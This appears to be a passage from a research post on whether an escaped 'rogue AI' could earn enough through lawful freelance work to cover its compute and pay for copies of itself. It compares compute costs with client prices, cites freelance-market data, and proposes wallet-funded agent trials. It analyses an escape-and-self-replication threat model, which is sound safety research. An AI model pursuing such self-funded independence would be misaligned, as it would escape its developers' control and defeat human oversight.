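A rogue AI that avoided Anthropic's markup on Fable 5 could plausibly make money in cases where a paying customer of Anthropic would lose it. Anthropic's customers paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them in the first half of 2026, so $150 worth of Fable 5 might use about $22 of compute, or $44 if chips now rent for twice what Anthropic agreed to pay. A rogue AI whose compute costs were two thirds higher than a company's would spend $37 to $73 on a project that earned it $45 to $95 on average. The cost estimates rely on an average over Anthropic's whole business, though, and the income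 assumes that clients would pay an anonymous seller the full price paid to a human.

### Who would earn first

When a model becomes good enough for a rogue copy to cover its own costs by working, legitimate copies will usually be just as good. For example, Anthropic sold access to Fable 5, so any company or freelancer who could pay could use it for the same jobs as a rogue copy. This supports the argument that competition would leave a rogue AI little to earn, except when nobody sells access to the escaped model.

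Legitimate users can also profit from a model that can't yet work alone. A freelancer can give an AI the parts of a job it does well and finish the rest herself, so AI can lower the price of small jobs before any agent can support itself. This seems to have started. The Chinese business news site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that Upwork's managers acknowledged in the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. That range includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index, which paid $200.

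The article also cites the data company Vollna, which found that job postings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including a 32 percent drop in writing and a 27 percent drop in IT and networking. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90 percent more generative AI and creative contracts than a year earlier, but average income per contract was 13 percent lower. A weak economy or a shift to other websites could explain some of the lost postings. The rise in contracts at lower pay is closer to what the competition argument predicts, though the drop in pay is modest and the newer contracts may be smaller.

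Demand for bigger jobs looks stronger. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related freelance projects. Bigger projects probably need more discussion with the client, which would make them harder for an agent working alone.

The agents' poor results are therefore consistent with the argument that a rogue AI could make its money early. Few agents, if any, could cover their costs with lawful work in mid-2026, so self-supporting agents have hardly begun to compete with one another, and larger jobs may still sell at close to human prices. If a much more capable model escaped before anyone sold its equal, it would enter a market where a single project could pay $600. This could happen fairly soon, since the share of index projects that the best agent could finish rose sixfold in under eight months.

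A rogue AI may never be able to profit from small jobs, because people using AI could push the price below its costs before any rogue AI could do the work alone. Whether it could profit from larger jobs depends on how quickly companies start selling finished projects once a model can do them without help.

A six-month trial could test this by giving several agents a wallet and a model that anyone can rent, with no human help. Outsiders would be able to check the accounts, which would include every cost. If the agents saved enough to pay for copies of themselves and kept their margins as other sellers adopted the same model, that would count against the competition argument. If they made money for a few weeks and then only broke even as the price of their work fell, that would support the argument about the long run, and their savings from those weeks would show how much an early start is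 worth.

Researchers could measure how much working alone reduces agents' earnings by adding a second group that uses the same model but has company accounts and a person to call on. If the agents without help earned nearly as much as this group, a rogue AI could earn more from lawful work than the trials so far suggest.

The Remote Labor Index could provide a cheaper test if its operators published each agent's spending on every project and asked freelancers each year what they would now charge for the same work. If agents could finish half the projects while the typical price stayed near $200, a rogue AI would have a good chance to save money before competition drove prices down. If the price fell toward the cost of compute while agents could still finish only a sixth of the projects, most of the profit would disappear before a rogue AI could earn it.
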